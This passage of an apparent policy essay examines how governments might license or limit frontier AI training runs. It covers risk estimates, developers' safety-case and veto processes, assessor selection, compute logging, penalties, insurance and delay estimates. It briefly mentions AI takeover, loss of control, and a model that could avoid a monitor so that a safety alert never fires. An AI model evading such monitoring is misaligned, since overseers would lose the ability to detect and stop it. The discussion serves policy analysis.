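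None of these rules requires outside approval before a run begins, partly by design. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and gives the government ways to verify their claims. The evidence this produces should inform later laws. This is a reasonable way to start for a legislature that doesn't yet know which rules would work, but it leaves the decision on each run with the company.

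### What developers have offered

OpenAI has gone further than the law requires in deciding when its own runs may continue. Its September guidelines require a team to write safety documentation for a frontier reinforcement learning run. A member of another team then looks for holes in the argument, separately assesses the risk and writes a dissenting report, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). The training team has to respond. The senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run.

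The guidelines also require a training run to pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The company must have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case. Auditors must have enough access to check the documentation. The dissenting report seems the most useful of these requirements for a regulator to copy, because it makes someone inside the company responsible for finding the unlikely case that dominates the mean.

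OpenAI kept its largest run on hold in August because it wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, but it gave no probability that would have allowed the run to proceed. Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both may have been right, since they had different models and safeguards, but an outsider can't tell without a common standard.

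Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved towards government control of training. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The proposal would let the government block a model's deployment, but it did not mention blocking a training run.

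By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing the frontier. Companies would assess the risk each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. If either step posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block it through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

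This comes close to a licence for each run, except that no number defines "unacceptable". Officials could set one later, but until then each refusal would depend on their judgement.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and check that those practices work as described. Anthropic has begun working with some. An embedded evaluator could see the estimates that a company chose not to submit, which would be very hard to discover from outside.

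### Estimates shaped to pass

Under a rule based on the mean, the invented company's run can pass without any change to the median. If the company lowers the 95th percentile from 100 in a million to 19 in a million, the mean falls to 5 in a million, which is low enough. The company could justify that change with good research on the worst cases, or with a panel of experts, real or simulated, who happened to be confident. The application would look much the same in each case.

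The company could also hire several assessors and submit only the lowest estimate, without anyone lying. If one honest assessor in ten would put this run below the limit, a company that hires one assessor has a 10% chance of passing, while a company that hires five who work independently has a 41% chance. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an optimistic estimate would be hard to punish.

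The regulator can fix this by choosing the assessors, or at least by requiring the company to register them in advance and submit every result. It could also track how well each assessor predicts outcomes that occur often enough to measure, such as how many high-priority alerts a run will produce or how long outside testers will need to get past the safeguards. An assessor who predicted 2 alerts when there were 20 should have to use a wider range next time. A bad record would be a reason to distrust an assessor's estimate of 1 in a million, though a good record would not prove the estimate right.

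All this requires people who can judge the evidence, and they are scarce. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more highly qualified staff. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team that implements the AI Act to 200. They also complained that nobody at the office was assigned to follow frontier developments. Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists by paying much more than government usually does, although it has no regulation to enforce.

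Companies recruit from the same small group. One writer of *Trust but Verify* is now at Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports, and one of the advisers is at OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge in both directions, but an evaluator who may soon want a job at a company has a reason not to annoy it. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic calls for governments and industry to ensure independent evaluators have standards, funding and enough access to models. Funding from a fee on all developers would be safer than payment by the company under review.

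### Runs that nobody declares

A company might avoid applying to the authority by hiding a training run or describing it as something else, such as routine work for customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest making this harder by having each company log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours of use. The company would then classify each job, partly with AI and partly by hand, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify.

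Chips that appear in purchase records but not in the logs would be a warning sign. Misclassified jobs would be harder to find, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of research that advances capabilities, and propose counting any work that has that effect.

Foreign runs are a larger gap. An American regulator could require American companies to report their runs abroad, but it could not inspect a Chinese company's data centre without China's consent. Amodei mentions a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. It may help contain an accident, but it gives neither government the right to examine a run before it starts. Scher and colleagues propose that the two countries lead a coalition that limits the scale of training, and they make verification central because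 the parties don't trust one another.

### Harm too large for a penalty

Fines can't do much to enforce a limit on catastrophic risk. Suppose obeying a refusal would delay a company by six months and cost it $1 billion. Even if the authorities were certain to catch it, a $1 million fine would be a thousandth of what the company gained by going ahead.

Lawsuits over the harm itself can cost a company far more, but still much less than the largest harms, and no one could sue after an extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are a $10 trillion loss. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most a tenth of that, and its owners can usually lose no more than their shares.

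Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every regulation, but he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and says liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

Enforcement therefore has to work before the harm occurs. The regulator needs the power to stop a run, and breaking a stop order should leave a company worse off than complying with it. The regulator might withdraw a company's permission to train frontier models, or require data centres to cut off the computation. Penalties for individual executives, such as prison sentences, could also help, because a company can pay a fine out of its profits.

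### What could do the job instead

A regulator that doubts its ability to judge individual applications could use the risk limit to set a capability trigger. Suppose it calculates that, with ordinary safeguards, a model that can guide a trained virologist in making a pandemic virus carries a mean risk of 3 in a million, while one that can guide a novice carries 30 in a million. It would set the trigger at the ability to guide a novice and require safeguards that reduce the risk at least sixfold. A panel could repeat this calculation every year or two using several competing estimates, so no applicant could shape the result to fit its own run, but a mistake would affect every run rather than just one.

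OpenAI's proposal for shared industry standards is similar but isn't based on a risk limit. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, and the first check would be of how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. One measure of progress would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It is easy to measure during training, but a regulator would need other tests to learn which dangerous tasks a model can perform.

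Rules that require specific safeguards are the easiest to inspect. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. An inspector could set off a test alert without warning and time the response. This would show that the safeguard works as described, but not that it is enough, because a model that could avoid the monitor would never set off the alert.

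A charge on risk would make companies pay for the danger they create. For the invented application, the charge would be

50 in a million × 1,000,000 deaths × $10 million = $500 million

The company would have a strong reason to spend money on safety if that reduced the charge. But if the regulator used the median, the charge would be only $10 million, so arguing over the estimate could save the company $490 million. A charge also lets a rich company buy permission to endanger everyone else. A charge would make more sense in addition to a limit than in place of one.

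The advantage of insurance is that the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. But no insurer can pay $10 trillion. If its cover stopped at $10 billion, its expected loss on this run would be $500,000, a thousandth of the charge above, and the premium would reflect only that part of the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 similarly caps the total liability of American reactor owners, and it combines private insurance with a shared industry fund. Insurance could still be useful for smaller accidents, because insurers would inspect companies' security and compare their records.

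A cap on training or research, like the one in the treaty that MIRI's researchers propose, doesn't require estimating probabilities. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies use no more than 15% of their computation to advance capabilities and the rest for customers and safety research. In their example of a company today, advancing capabilities takes about 64%. But a cap treats careful and careless companies alike, and a dangerous run could stay within it.

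*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists a ceiling on risk per month among the AI Futures Project's proposals. Such a ceiling would be closer to a per-run limit, and the regulator would not have to decide where one run ends and the next begins. The regulator would still need a risk estimate, and a new one every month.

### If no run could pass

The AI Futures Project has a more basic objection to Amodei's plan that also applies to a strict limit. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that reducing the risks that far would require many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The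 American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

The group's estimates of what current proposals would achieve help to explain its concern:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks, for full automation of AI research |
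| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months, for the same milestone |
| Capping capability research at 15% of computation | About a year, for an "intelligence explosion" |

These are median or rough figures from the group's own models, and Lifland thinks the first is somewhat too low. The differences between them are more reliable than the exact numbers. Even the cap, the strongest measure in the table, would gain only about a year, and Larsen and Dean don't expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to arrange something more durable.

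In one scenario of Gan's economic model, development at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. Moving computation from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 14%, which is still 140 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 1,000 for all runs combined. The 25% is an assumption, but anyone who accepts a figure near it should expect a strict limit to rule out every frontier run for years.

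If so, the limit would act as a halt. A regulator that finds every available option too dangerous should say no, so this is not a reason to loosen the limit. But like any halt, it might do little if only one country enforced it. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, the United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

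Someone who puts the risk much lower will find this plan far too burdensome, and surveys of experts suggest the disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon. Any official ruling on an application would face the same uncertainty. Given the current state of risk assessment, Lifland expects contested judgement calls whenever a government decides whether to block a run. He still wants governments to have that power, because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh the public's risk against its own benefit.
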